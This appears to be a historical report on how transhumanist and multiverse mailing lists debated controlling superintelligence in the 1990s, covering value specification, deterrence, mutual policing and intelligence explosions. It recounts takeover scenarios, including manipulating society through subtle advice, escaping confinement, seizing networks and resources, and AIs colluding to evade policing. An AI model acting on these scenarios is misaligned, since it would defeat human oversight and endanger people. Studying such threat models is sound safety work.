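# How transhumanist and multiverse mailing lists discussed the control of superintelligence before 2017

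## The mailing lists, their members and their archives

From the mid-1990s to 2016, members of several email lists argued over how people could control a superintelligence and what goals it should have. A superintelligence (members also wrote "SI" or "Power") is a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field. Most members were transhumanists, who hope to use technology to move past the limits of the human body and mind. Others had joined to discuss the idea that every possible universe exists. The control problem is how to ensure that a superintelligence does not act against people. Value specification means stating what it should aim for, or getting it to learn this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and the cryptographer Wei Dai took part in the discussions and later shaped the study of both.

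A subscriber to an email discussion list sent a message to one address, and a program copied it to everybody else on the list. Replies usually quoted the lines they answered and kept the subject line, so that messages under one subject formed a thread. Where a second program turned the messages into web pages, the discussions survive with names and dates. Nobody refereed the posts, and writers seldom gave references, which makes the lists lively to read but hard to use as evidence of who got an idea from whom.

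### The lists

The Extropians list began in 1991 under the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation. The institute's director, Greg Burch (1998), recalled in *META: List Principles, Guidelines and Procedures* that at first only members and paying subscribers could join, and that most of them knew each other in person. The fee was dropped in about 1995, and strangers began to join. In 2003 the institute moved the list to a new platform and renamed it extropy-chat.

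In July 1996 the institute's president, Max More, posted a version of its principles. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) called for more intelligence, unlimited lifespans, an end to natural and political limits on what people can become, and free markets instead of central control by experts. Extropianism was the optimistic, free-market branch of transhumanism. The next day Hanson (1996), replying under the same title, wondered how far the list's members shared More's attitudes. He guessed that they were mainly united by technical understanding and a willingness to think carefully about the future.

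A separate "transhuman" list was already running in 1996. The World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded in 1998, had its own list. Conversations moved between that list and extropy-chat. In February 2005, for example, the astronomer Amara Graps (2005), in *Of Transhumanists*, quoted an exchange from one list on the other. The AGI list, active by May 2003, served people interested in building artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do the full range of human mental work.

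Dai announced the Everything List to the Extropians on 15 January 1998, as a place to discuss "the idea that all possible universes exist". The opening questions in Dai (1998), *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list*, were about probability: what the set of possible universes is, and how an observer should work out which of them to expect to be in. Dai offered three papers to start from, by Bostrom, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and the physicist Max Tegmark. None of this was about controlling machines, but it led Dai to a decision theory that others later applied to machines.

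### The main line and the people on several lists

Most histories of AI alignment follow one chain of people and institutions, which this report calls the main line. It runs from SL4, an email list that Yudkowsky set up, and the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), through the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The Extropians list was not separate from this chain, so an argument found in both places doesn't necessarily count as two discoveries.

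Yudkowsky and the entrepreneur Brian Atkins met on the Extropians list and founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000. The archive shows some of the preparations. In September 1999, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked the list how the Extropy Institute had started, who paid for it and how it found volunteers, and added that readers could guess why. On 18 April 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) announced on the same list that a first version of his long text on Friendly AI was in circulation, and said it was more than twice as long as the rest of the larger paper it had grown out of. "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's name for AI designed to be benevolent to humans, though other list members used the term more loosely.

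The table shows when five people posted to each list. The years come from dated posts, so a person may have taken part for longer than the years shown. A dash means only that no dated post has turned up.

| | Extropians or extropy-chat | Everything List | SL4 | AGI list | World Transhumanist Association | Later main-line home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 1997 | paper on the starting list, 1998 | – | – | co-founder, 1998 | Future of Humanity Institute |
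| Yudkowsky | 1999–2001 | – | 2003 | 2003 | – | Overcoming Bias, LessWrong |
| Hanson | 1996 | – | – | – | – | Overcoming Bias |
| Dai | 1997–2003 | 1998–2010 | 2002–2008 | – | – | LessWrong |
| Bill Hibbard | 2006 | – | 2006 | 2006 | 2006 | – |

Dai is the strongest link between the multiverse list and the rest. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* records threads that Dai started in 2002 on the Extropians list, the Everything List and SL4. On 14 March 2010, Dai introduced LessWrong to the Everything List, so even subscribers who had never heard of the transhumanists had a pointer to the main line's arguments.

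The lists also overlapped because people sometimes sent the same message to several of them. On 15 June 2006 Hibbard (2006), a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, sent a reply about two of Yudkowsky's draft papers to SL4, the World Transhumanist Association's list, extropy-chat and the AGI list. Three years earlier Yudkowsky (2003) had answered a critique by Hibbard in a message to both SL4 and the AGI list. A count of how many communities discussed an objection can therefore be too high, because the same email may appear in four archives.

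### What members had already read

Members of the lists also had reading in common. Isaac Asimov's robot stories had made three laws famous: a robot may not harm a human or let one come to harm; it must obey humans unless that breaks the first law; and it must protect itself unless that breaks either of the others. The philosopher Laszlo Versenyi objected in 1974 that the first law is useless unless the robot has almost unlimited knowledge of what is good or bad for people in every situation. List members knew the laws well enough to contrast their own ideas with them. In a 2006 message, Hibbard explained the choice of a learning approach partly by the "unresolvable ambiguities" in Asimov's rules.

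The mathematician I. J. Good supplied the idea of an intelligence explosion, the rapid growth in machine intelligence that would follow once machines improve their own design. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, collected Good's statements in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas posted under the name lukeprog (2012). By 1959 Good had written that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. In 1970 he answered the suggestion that operators could just cut the power. The machine, he wrote, could recommend who its operators should be, and see that they were well paid and too old to worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. Good concluded that people should watch the machine's motives.

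Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) was among the first ten books that More recommended with the principles. Moravec, a roboticist, granted that intelligent machines threaten human existence but argued for building them anyway. He reasoned that a virus, an asteroid or some other disaster would arrive sooner or later, and that a bigger and more competent culture would have a better chance of surviving it.

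In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge published an essay on the coming "Singularity" that contains the best-known argument against locking up a superintelligence. He imagines a person confined to a house and able to communicate only with captors who think a million times more slowly. Ten years of thought for the prisoner would take about five minutes of the captors' time. Within a few years of subjective time, the person could come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to the prisoner's release. The essay also quotes Good on the ultraintelligent machine, so list members who had read only Vinge had also come across Good's idea.

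Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had several links to the lists. He wrote a 1984 afterword to Vinge's novella *True Names*, which was on More's reading list. Muehlhauser's timeline cites the afterword among works on how orders given to a machine can go wrong. Minsky also sat on the Extropy Institute's council of advisers, according to its *Transhumanist FAQ*. In an October 2000 thread on "friendly AI" research, Yudkowsky (2000) told the Extropians of a warning Minsky had given in conversation: an AI asked to settle the Goldbach conjecture, a famous open problem about prime numbers, might kill everyone to stop them from getting in its way. The post brought this example to subscribers who had not read Minsky. Yudkowsky said he considered it an early stage of the problem.

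Many of these arguments assume that a machine has a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and that the machine tries to make this number as high as possible. Good used such numbers in a 1970 paper to compare a human society in which most people live in misery with a society of machines with no conscious being to enjoy it. He gave the first a negative utility and the second a utility of zero, and so preferred the second.

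As an illustration, suppose an agent values human misery at −5, an empty machine world at 0 and a flourishing human world at +5. It must either leave humanity alone or replace it, and it thinks that humanity, left alone, has a 40% chance of flourishing and a 60% chance of misery. Leaving humanity alone is then worth 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, which is less than 0, so the agent replaces humanity. If misery counts as −1 instead, leaving humanity alone is worth 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4, and humanity survives. The agent is equally intelligent in both cases and makes no mistake in either. Its decision depends on the value assigned to misery, which somebody had to choose, and that is why value specification looked so hard to the people who took utility functions seriously.

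### Telling a borrowed argument from a new one

Suppose that a subscriber in 1996 and another in 2014 both write that nobody could switch a superintelligence off, because it would persuade its operators not to. The later writer may have got the argument from the earlier one, directly or through others (transmission), or may have thought of it independently (independent recurrence). It is also quite possible that both had read Vinge. In that case, neither got the argument from the other, but their agreement still isn't evidence that people tend to reach the conclusion on their own.

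Four kinds of evidence help to separate these cases: dates, citations, membership and wording. Dates show only which way an argument could have travelled. A citation or a quoted passage is close to proof of transmission, but its absence means little on an informal list. Membership shows opportunity, since somebody who posted on the Extropians list the week an argument appeared there could have read it, though many subscribers to a busy list skipped most threads. Wording is often the most telling evidence. Two people can conclude independently that confinement will fail, but if both mention the Goldbach conjecture, they probably share a source. The next step is to find out whether that source is one of them or Minsky.

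Independent recurrence is therefore the hardest conclusion to establish. There must be no citation of the earlier writer, no distinctive shared wording, no sign that the later writer was reading where the argument had appeared, and no book that both are likely to have known. For anyone active on the Extropians list, the last condition almost always fails if Asimov, Good, Moravec, Minsky or Vinge had already made the argument. The best candidates are arguments that none of these writers had made, from people with no visible connection to the main line of discussion.

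### What survives of the record

This report relies on the lists' archives, and the most important one, that of the Extropians list, is missing its earliest posts. Muehlhauser wrote in his timeline that the subscribers had agreed to keep posts from before 1998 private, and that publishing them would require permission from everyone involved. Dai then put a copy of the surviving archive on a public site, noticed that it included posts from 1996 and 1997, and asked why they were supposed to be private. Muehlhauser replied on 23 May 2012, "I probably got the year wrong."

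Posts from the summer of 1996 confirm that the agreement existed but show that the year was wrong. On 2 August, in *History/archive of list*, Tim Freeman (1996) explained that the former list had been private, that forwarding a message had required its writer's permission, and that anything of value on it was therefore "essentially lost". The next day, in a thread asking about an archive, More (1996) wrote that the first five years had no archive and that the current one was a couple of weeks old. In *ANNOUNCE: ExI BBS*, the list's administrator, David McFadzean (2002), described the archive as complete from July 1996 on. The change from private to public therefore dates to July 1996, and the posts of 1996 and 1997 in Dai's copy were public from the day they were sent.

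Much of the early Extropians archive survived in private copies. Hanson had many megabytes of old messages and suggested that one volunteer collect everybody's copies and permission to publish, then run a program to remove messages from anyone who had not agreed. More (1996), in *Old Extropians Archives*, backed the idea and reported having almost all the posts on floppy disks. Nearly two weeks later, More was still asking who had volunteered. In June 1999, Yudkowsky learned that the early years were missing from the public record and compared the loss to the burning of the library of Alexandria. More (1999), in the thread *Nextropians*, replied that practically everything since 1991 or 1992 was safe and that at least a couple of other people probably had it too. There is no sign that anybody has published it since.

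The missing years include what may have been the Extropians list's busiest stretch. Tim May, a co-founder of the Cypherpunks list on cryptography and privacy, had been one of the Extropians' most active contributors. In *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists*, May (1996) recalled that for most of 1993 the Extropians produced more messages a day than the Cypherpunks did. Traffic then collapsed. The statistics that James Wilson (1994) forwarded in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23* show 24 messages from 21 people between 23 May and 3 June 1994, and by January 1996 May was hearing of less than one a day. Vinge's essay also came out in 1993, so we cannot check what the Extropians first said about it on the list most likely to discuss it.

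The later records have smaller problems. The surviving archive is large, with about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (2026), a project to make it searchable. A member of both lists told the project's maker that extropy-chat's archive begins about a year and a half after Dai's copy ends. The gap may be shorter, since the timeline of Dai's writings lists an Extropians thread as late as August 2003. In 1998 More announced, in *META: Extropians list to become two lists*, a plan to split the list into an open list and a members-only list, where arguments could have gone unrecorded.

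The dates on archived messages are sometimes wrong. The index for August 2000, *Extropians By Subject*, lists messages dated from July 1996 to February 2036. When a date matters, a message's place in its thread is a safer guide, because a reply cannot come before the text it quotes.

The institute's magazine, *Extropy*, fills part of the early gap. Deku-shrub, a LessWrong contributor, has recovered most issues from 1988 to 1996, which include articles on AI. But a finished article doesn't show who raised objections in the thread where the writer tried out the idea.

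Claims about who was first must therefore be limited. If the earliest known version of an argument is in a post of January 1997, it is the earliest surviving version on a public list, and somebody else may have made the same point in a post saved on More's floppy disks. It is also harder to show that ideas were developed independently. In the 1999 exchange, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Nextropians*, admitted to having picked up the impression that the list started in 1996, and so had not been studying the earlier posts. Yudkowsky could still have absorbed ideas from them indirectly, because More, Hanson and Hal Finney, a programmer who had joined in August 1991 (Finney, 1996), had been on the list in those years and were still posting. Any of them could have repeated an argument from 1993 without saying, or remembering, where it came from.

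## Dependence, policing or shared values: the Extropians debate of 1996

In late August 1996, little more than a month after the Extropians' public archive begins, list members discussed what would happen to people once machines could outthink them, in a thread called "Thinking about the future...". List member David Musick saw no reason to think humans would keep control past a certain point, and doubted that present forms of life would have much chance. This did not trouble him. He called it survival of the fittest, and remarked that people are all for that when they are the fittest.

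In *Controlling AI*, Peter Voss (1996), who later founded several AI companies, quoted these lines and answered, "I'll die trying!" He cared about AI only to the extent that it would expand his own life and the lives of people dear to him. His reply of 25 August started an offshoot of the thread. By 4 September, list members had suggested giving machines the same purposes as people, making machines depend on people, and leaving machines to police one another.

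### Giving machines our purposes

Voss wanted "major breakthroughs in philosophy, ethics and psychology before AI outsmarts us totally". He reasoned that if designers knew what life is for, how people arrive at their values and how to motivate themselves, they would have a chance of building AI that shared their purposes. He expected such a machine to have some basic pain and pleasure motivator and some preassigned goals, with Asimov's laws in mind. His other strategy was to build AI as an extension of human minds before it became too autonomous. Both strategies required people to design the machine deliberately rather than leave its design to chance or evolution.

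The weak point is the timetable, because philosophers have long argued about the purpose of life and Voss gave no reason to expect them to settle the question before engineers built a superintelligence. He did not propose slowing the engineers down either, and added that he was no statist.

Dan Clemmensen, another member, had already argued that such a plan was hopeless. Broderick (2002), in *Paths to the Singularity*, reposted to SL4 an essay that Clemmensen had last revised in April 1996 and believed lost. It argued that a superintelligence would turn out either "good" or "bad". Delay would probably achieve nothing if it was going to be bad, and would sacrifice everyone who died in the meantime if it was going to be good. Clemmensen thought it was futile to try to design a good one, because either another group would build one first or the finished machine would report that its makers'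 efforts had made no difference.

The point about another group is serious and applies to any plan that takes longer than the careless alternative. The rest of the argument assumes its conclusion. If design has even a small influence on what a machine values, some delays change which kind of machine gets built, and the case for hurrying no longer follows. Clemmensen partly admitted such an influence in the same essay when he warned that a superintelligence that began as a partnership between people and computers might do "something weird" if the people had a racist or fascist agenda, at least until it outgrew them. By September he was asking how transhumanists could help a superintelligence adopt a morality that preserved humanity.

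On 26 August, More sided with Voss and promised to encourage AI researchers to build in values that would make their machines less likely to destroy people or disregard their interests. He was not very worried, because he expected most research to go into specialised systems for jobs such as air traffic control and drug discovery. "That's where the money lies," he wrote. He still expected somebody to put the components together eventually, just to show that it could be done. His commercial forecast, which was his main reason for not worrying, was wrong, since the most heavily funded AI systems of the 2020s are general-purpose.

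Not everybody agreed that human survival should come first. Stephen de Vries asked whether people would rather live on through their genes or through their ideas. More wanted neither and preferred to go on living himself. In a further offshoot, *AI at all costs*, which the archive misdates to 2002, de Vries said he was loyal to complexity and to a "life force" running through all living things, and that he would not stand in the way of a superior intelligence. Voss replied that anyone who truly believed that he could be sacrificed to a life force was extremely dangerous. This disagreement was a problem for the plan to share "our" purposes with a machine, because even two members of one small list, who both hoped to live forever in some sense, could not agree on whether the machine should spare them.

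### Whether the purposes would last

*Controlling AI* (Sandberg, 1996) raised a different objection to Voss. Anders Sandberg, then a student in Stockholm and later a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, thought it very hard to give an AI preassigned goals, because a system that was flexible enough to be useful, or that evolved, would probably change them. He allowed that evolution might favour certain stable purposes, and that machines evolving by themselves would then drift towards them. This would do little to reassure Voss, because evolution keeps whatever helps a thing persist and spread, which need not include looking after humans.

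*controlling AI* (1996), an unsigned post of 27 August, answered with a proposal to build machines that would love people as people love their children, friends and pets. The writer argued that what humans love is more or less arbitrary. Evolution made us fond of waterfalls and not of stagnant ponds, the writer said, and a designer could just as easily choose something else for a machine to love. The writer also expected such a machine to pass the trait on, since it would want any successor it designed to care about the same things.

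This is a good reply to one version of Sandberg's worry. A machine that cherishes people has a reason not to build a successor that doesn't, because it will judge the plan by its present goals and see that the successor would put those people at risk. The reply does not cover machines that change in other ways, such as through copying errors or through competition in which less affectionate machines multiply faster. It also makes it more important to get the first design right, because a machine built with a slightly mistaken idea of love would have the same reason to protect the mistake.

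The writer thought a love response should be no harder to design than a pleasure response. This is doubtful, because a machine can receive pleasure as a simple signal, but to love people in a way they would welcome, it must know what a person is and what is good for people. Versenyi made the same complaint about Asimov's first law. The writer's favourite comparison, a pet dog, shows the difficulty. A dog whose owner feeds it, plays with it and takes it to the vet has a pleasant life, but the owner decides nearly everything in it. The writer would accept being a pet with "reasonable volition and freedom" and assured readers that "we could ensure that too", but did not explain how.

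Sandberg suggested on the same day that values might be hard to code and that people could instead bring an AI up like a child, an idea he took from the science-fiction writer David Brin. He thought an AI that lived on the internet might side with people against internet censorship, because censorship would limit it as well. Brin's method avoids having to write the values down, but children inherit dispositions that make them responsive to an upbringing, and somebody would have to build similar dispositions into an AI. The censorship example is about shared interests, and an AI that opposed censorship alongside people may have quite different aims once the censorship ended.

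### Making people indispensable

Sandberg preferred to start AI off as an extension of human minds. People and machines would then grow dependent on each other, and humans would "hitch a ride into a posthuman world" as an old but important subsystem. He compared them to the brainstem, which nobody can live without. In a post to the main thread on 26 August, he imagined humans as parts of larger organisms, contributing qualities such as optimism, values and pattern recognition. Over time, humans might become as necessary to these organisms as organelles, which began as separate microbes, are to our cells.

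This idea is attractive because it assumes very little about the machine's goals. Whatever the machine wants, it will look after a part it cannot do without. But we keep our brainstems because we cannot replace them, whereas a superintelligence may be able to redesign itself. The unsigned post objected that a machine that merely depended on people might redesign itself or its descendants to stop depending on them. Dependence therefore protects people only while replacing them is difficult or expensive. The idea works best if machines improve slowly and humans can improve along with them.

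Sandberg also hoped that machines and people might live in different places. To a superintelligent being made of dry nanomachines, Earth would be a version of hell, with corrosive air and a deep gravity well, while the asteroid belt offers materials that are much easier to collect. The machines could settle there and trade their products for interesting biological experiences. More replied that there might be a dangerous period before that. He thought superintelligence would probably arrive before really good robots, so for a while the machines would live in the computer networks that people relied on for crucial functions. People would be in a strong position if the machines still needed human hands, but the machines could use their hold over the networks for extortion. He concluded that researchers had to pay attention to the values they built into the machines.

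### Institutions instead of values

Hanson responded to that conclusion by telling More that he attributed too much to values and too little to social institutions. The United States is not usually at war with Mexico, Hanson argued, but this has little to do with how much individual Americans value Mexican lives. Likewise, affection is not what keeps tall people from slaughtering short people. Armies deter nations, laws deter criminals, and people need one another. Hanson expected little trouble from AIs that owned property, had alliances with nations and companies, and were not enslaved. He warned, however, that people had something to fear from an AI that could do their job better for less pay.

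Bostrom (1996), posting from a London School of Economics address, asked in *Thinking about the future* whether Hanson meant that social circumstances largely determine people's values, so that the framework of a society is the main influence on how powerful agents behave. Hanson said no, he meant that legal and military deterrence prevent violence across a wide variety of values. On 30 August Bostrom asked whether the idea was that a somewhat malicious AI would hold back because harming people was illegal and the police would come and get it. Hanson confirmed that it was. In the worst case, he said, people would hunt the machine down and kill it, and if that was not enough of a deterrent they might kill all its kin, which he called "an ancient idea".

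Deterrence works better when an AI has more to lose, as an invented example shows. Suppose an AI owns property that it values at 100 and could try to seize more, worth 50. If it fails, the police take everything, and if it succeeds, it has 150. Obeying the law leaves it with 100, so the seizure is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above two-thirds. If the AI's own property is worth just 10, the threshold falls to one-sixth. Hanson was therefore right to make ownership part of the plan, as an enslaved AI has almost nothing to lose. The calculation doesn't depend on what the AI wants the property for. This is deterrence's real advantage over Voss's approach, which requires somebody to get the machine's goals right.

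The plan is fragile when the prize is large. If taking most of the world's wealth is worth 10,000 to an AI that owns 100, the AI should try whenever its chance of success is above about 1%, so the police would have to be almost certain to win. Hanson's examples do not test this, because tall people are not much stronger than short ones and have no prospect of taking everything. The threat against kin is weaker still, because it can deter only an AI that cares what happens to its kin. That is an assumption about values, and the plan's merit was that it needed so few such assumptions.

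### How far ahead one machine could get

In a reply of 3 September, Bostrom distinguished a "moderate" AI from the machines transhumanists had in mind. If a moderate AI misbehaved in a laboratory, people would switch it off. If it was running, say, a banking system, it might cause large economic losses but hardly total destruction. Bostrom then described a machine a million times faster than a human brain, with a correspondingly large memory. It could look like "a perfectly decent machine" while making suggestions that each seemed very reasonable but together shifted a society's attitudes and policies. If a single such machine was malicious, he thought it could probably annihilate humanity within decades, even if society had been determined from the start to take precautions.

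Bostrom argued that society is close to chaotic, so small disturbances can have large and unexpected results. To steer it, a machine would have to find regularities that people would mistake for irrelevant coincidences. How many there are depends on how much psychology and sociology remains to be discovered. The argument also depends on how close humanity already is to some disaster, such as a deadly virus made by accident in medical research, or an incident that sets China and the United States against each other. Bostrom had no estimate for either. His conclusion about the odds is stronger than these premises allow, but a much weaker one would still damage Hanson's plan, because the police cannot arrest a machine they don't suspect.

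Hanson conceded that in the case Bostrom described, with one mean super-AI and the rest of the world far behind, "we would be at its mercy". He added that the same was true of one person controlling any vastly superior technology, whether nuclear weapons or homemade black holes. But he thought that realistically no AI would be very far ahead of the others, "so they can police each other". From then on, the two agreed that a lone superintelligence would be dangerous but disagreed about whether there would be one.

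On 4 September, Bostrom gave two reasons to doubt that the AIs would be close. The first was that an AI might become clever enough to think of a radical improvement to its own design, which would make it cleverer and help it find the next improvement sooner. It might, for example, be the first to use nanotechnology efficiently, which would require only access to a laboratory. The AI would already have won before anybody else noticed there was a contest. Bostrom said he thought this was Clemmensen's view, which is rare direct evidence of where an argument came from, although Good had described the same loop decades earlier and Vinge's essay had repeated it.

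Clemmensen certainly held this view, in a more extreme form. On 3 September he told Bostrom that a malicious superintelligence would need weeks rather than decades, since it could quickly increase its own intelligence by adding computing capacity. In the April essay, a machine slightly better than the best humans at technical invention would rewrite its own software and take over the internet's computers within a few hours. It would then buy control of suitable companies and order automated machine tools from them. Clemmensen estimated that a human-level intelligence would need between a few days and three weeks to organise this second stage, and that the machine might do it in hours. He did not say how he had reached these figures, which leave almost no time for factories to build and deliver anything.

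Hanson's plan requires AIs to be close enough in ability to police one another, which depends mostly on how fast they improve. Suppose that the second-best AI is six months behind the best. If abilities double every 18 months, the leader is about 1.26 times as able as its rival, and the rival has a fair chance of restraining it. If abilities double every week, the same lag amounts to 26 doublings, and the leader is about 67 million times as able.

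Hanson and Clemmensen took up that question three weeks later, in a thread called "Darwinian Extropy". Hanson compared self-improvement with improving the world economy. People understand the basics of the economy and can change it for the better, he argued, but good changes are hard to find and each usually helps only a little. Clemmensen called the analogy inappropriate because people understand computers far better than they understand the economy, and capability had doubled every 18 months for 30 years. Computer companies were already using their own machines to design the next generation. In Clemmensen's view, the only reasons these companies had not set off an explosion were that they were not yet focused on improving themselves and their parts were not integrated tightly enough.

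Hanson expected the trend to continue but denied that it depended much on how clever the researchers were. If more or cleverer researchers would speed it up much, he argued, companies would be hiring many more of them or paying a much higher premium for intelligence. Good ideas were plentiful, and the big expense was the "grunge work" of trying them out, which depended on the size of the world market for computers. He wrote that people had already tried tightly integrated groups that worked on improving themselves, with poor success. He expected artificial minds to raise the rate of growth without a sudden burst, and he defended related views on growth for years afterwards.

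Hanson and Clemmensen both accepted the 30-year trend, so it could not settle their disagreement. Hanson's point about hiring is the best evidence in the exchange, but it concerns differences between human researchers. It is weak evidence about a mind well outside that range, or about one that could do the grunge work itself and run thousands of trials at once. Clemmensen never showed that the doublings would come faster once a machine was in charge. A whole industry and its customers produced the trend he cited, which is roughly what Hanson had been saying.

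### Whether machines would police their relatives

Bostrom's other reason holds even if progress is slow. In that case, the first AI's discoveries would spread, and people would use them to build other AIs. These would in effect be its offspring, and could inherit its basic properties and even its values. If the first AI was bad, it might steer the development of computers until its successors tacitly agreed that they should finally get rid of "the human pest".

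He then listed ways the first AI might turn out bad. The cause could be an accident or a programming mistake. A bad group might have built it for military or commercial purposes, and its success would make the group powerful enough to put the same values into later machines. Or sufficiently intelligent beings might converge on the same values and see that it was best to annihilate humans, and he wondered whether in that case we should perhaps let it happen. In the last two cases policing would fail even if progress was slow and the first AI had no influence on the others, because all the potential police would share its values.

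Bostrom left accidents off the list of cases where policing was bound to fail, and an example shows why that is reasonable. Suppose each of five AIs has a 10% chance of turning out bad. If their makers worked separately and the faults are independent, the chance that all five are bad is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. If all five are copies of one design with a single possible fault, the chance is 10%, and the extra four AIs add no protection. A shared design also undermines Hanson's threat to hunt down an offender's kin, since the police may be kin themselves.

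The problem persists today. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Lewis Hammond and colleagues, 2025) divides the failures of groups of AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Of these, collusion, in which systems cooperate when people need them not to, is the one that would defeat mutual policing. Training AIs to get along with each other helps to prevent conflict but may make them worse at informing on each other. Many current agents also run on copies of the same few models, so they are more closely related than the offspring Bostrom had in mind. Hanson's proposal is still plausible where the AIs come from different makers and each has something to lose if another breaks the rules, but having a large number of AIs is not enough.

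### Harm without malice

So far Bostrom and Hanson had been discussing a malicious machine, and some members could not see why a machine would be malicious. In an unsigned post on 29 August, one asked what an AI would need, since it had no use for food, clothing or shelter, and why it would want to destroy people. Nadia Reed Raven St Crow, probably the same writer, raised the question again on 4 September, arguing that a network that corrected its own errors should notice a flaw like malice and eliminate it. St Crow added that a machine that could back itself up endlessly might not regard death as a threat, and so would have no reason to fear people unless they started dismantling it.

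Clemmensen had already given the most durable answer in the thread on 30 August, when he wrote that a superintelligence might destroy humanity without wanting to, as a side effect of something else, because it considered humanity unworthy of attention. His example was a machine that decides to increase its computing speed by gathering all the mass in the solar system, most of it from the sun, and turning it into computing units, which was "likely to be unhealthy for the humans". The machine might then compress all of it into a neutron star to become faster still. The April essay had already used the neutron star to illustrate how hard it would be to predict a superintelligence without knowing its motives, but the effect on humans was new in August.

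In Clemmensen's example, keeping machines and people in separate places, as Sandberg hoped, would not protect people, because a machine could take the sun without visiting Earth. The example also differs from the Goldbach warning that Yudkowsky later credited to Minsky, in which a machine kills people to stop them from interfering, because here people don't get in the way. St Crow, who doubted that machines would be malicious, found this scenario easy to imagine and compared it to paving over a forest to build a city.

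Clemmensen gave two reasons why a machine would want so much computing power. The first was that the only superintelligence that mattered was one motivated to become more intelligent, since each improvement would help it make further ones, and that its creators would very likely share this motive or they would not have built it. The second came on 31 August, in an offshoot thread titled "The SI That Ate Chicago". Clemmensen argued that a more intelligent machine can achieve most goals more readily, so increasing its intelligence is likely to be an intermediate goal whatever its final goal. This is the stronger argument because it does not depend on what the creators wanted. It is also an early statement of what later writers called instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will seek the same means.

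In *Thinking about the future*, Eric Watt Forste (1996) accepted that a superintelligence could manipulate a society, since books by ordinary humans had already caused so much turmoil, but he doubted that it would find destruction worthwhile. He argued that a great mind would have many projects, most of which would go better with human cooperation, so a desire to destroy civilisation would lose out to them. He thought most people's taste for violence loses out in the same way to their interest in sex, money and influence, which violence serves badly in a modern society. The brightest people seemed to him to pursue many different things at once, and if a superintelligence was like them, there would not be much to fear. He wondered whether he was refusing to see a danger and asked for solid counterarguments.

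Clemmensen supplied one the next day. A superintelligence might decide that increasing its computing capacity as much as possible would best serve its goals, and he could think of many goals for which this would be true. It might then convert all available resources for this purpose and wipe out humanity "as a trivial side effect".

Clemmensen's example refutes Forste's argument as stated. Forste had pictured destruction as one project among many, which the others would crowd out. In the example, destruction is a side effect of gathering the sun's mass, which nearly all projects can use. A mind with a hundred interests has, if anything, more uses for that mass than a mind with one. A variety of interests protects people only if one of those interests is their welfare and it carries enough weight to limit the rest. Clemmensen had told Bostrom on 3 September that unless a superintelligence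 had the active preservation of humanity as a goal, it was likely to destroy humanity anyway.

Clemmensen's point that more computing power helps with most goals does not show that a machine would want as much as possible. A machine asked to design one bridge needs a certain amount of computing and would gain almost nothing from far more. To conclude that a machine would want all available resources, Clemmensen had to assume either a goal with no natural stopping point or a machine that would use any amount of resources for a slightly greater chance of success. He also had to assume that nobody could stop the machine, and Hanson's argument applies to that assumption. Other AIs would have their own uses for the solar system and might well defend their share, even against a rival that meant no harm, though it is less clear whether they would defend humanity's share.

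### Hayek and the usefulness of people

Forste's other argument, about usefulness, drew on Friedrich Hayek, the economist who held that no central planner can gather the local knowledge scattered among millions of people, but that market prices let those people act on it. Forste recommended *The Constitution of Liberty* and *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, which he considered works on computation and the theory of knowledge as well as politics. He said they contained almost all the arguments he would use to persuade a superintelligence to cooperate. He thought anyone seriously worried about the danger should look for the flaws in Hayek's arguments before building the machine.

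Forste pointed out that a superintelligence by itself can only compute. It needs sensors and limbs to do anything else, and instead of wasting effort on building them, it could employ humans, the "five billion sophisticated supercomputers" that already have both. It could draw on their knowledge of local resources only through the market, or possibly by raising all humans to a higher level of intelligence. Forste wanted the second method used only on people who consented, and suggested reserving it for the transhumanists and using the market for everyone else.

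Clemmensen answered that all of this was true for a short time. Dealing with humans means contracts and management, he argued, and a superintelligence should find a better way within weeks. If he were part of the first one, he would increase his intelligence, gain control of a lot of money, and solve the remaining engineering problems of nanotechnology. He would then send orders to machine-tool manufacturers and hire people to build the first assemblers, machines that can build more of themselves. After that he could make whatever sensors and limbs he wanted. The superintelligence could work out most human knowledge from first principles and get much of the rest from people who agreed to have their minds copied into a computer.

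The plan supports part of Forste's case, because Clemmensen's superintelligence starts by using the market, with money, purchase orders and hired labour. But Hayek was writing about planners who are no cleverer than the people they plan for and who want to satisfy those people's wishes. A machine with no interest in what people want can ignore a great deal of the knowledge that only they have. It still needs to know where the metals are, but it could find them with instruments. Hayek's argument gives a superintelligence a reason to trade with people while they have something it can't get more cheaply elsewhere, but no reason to leave them their land and sunlight afterwards.

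Clemmensen was not pleased to have won the point. He wrote that if his morality contributed to the machine's, the machine would try to preserve humans who wished to remain human, but that he could not justify this with a utilitarian argument. He hoped the superintelligence would discover "a compelling reason to be nice to humanity".

Musick, whose shrug had provoked Voss in August, found Forste more persuasive. On 22 November, in *Transforming Ourselves*, Musick (1996) credited Forste with suggesting that advanced beings might use humans to process certain kinds of information, much as we use calculators. People with brain implants or virtual-reality suits could be paid to do parts of a large design task. Musick then argued that power is the ability to achieve one's goals and that the beings with the most willing helpers will achieve the most, so the most powerful beings will be those most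 valuable to others. These beings would want to make humans more intelligent, since cleverer partners are more useful.

This is a fair account of how to succeed among beings who can all help or hinder one another. Musick mentioned in passing that powerful beings would hire humans "as long as there wasn't a more efficient device to carry out the task", and whether the account applies to a superintelligence depends on that condition.

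## A machine that can reward itself: Bostrom's post of January 1997

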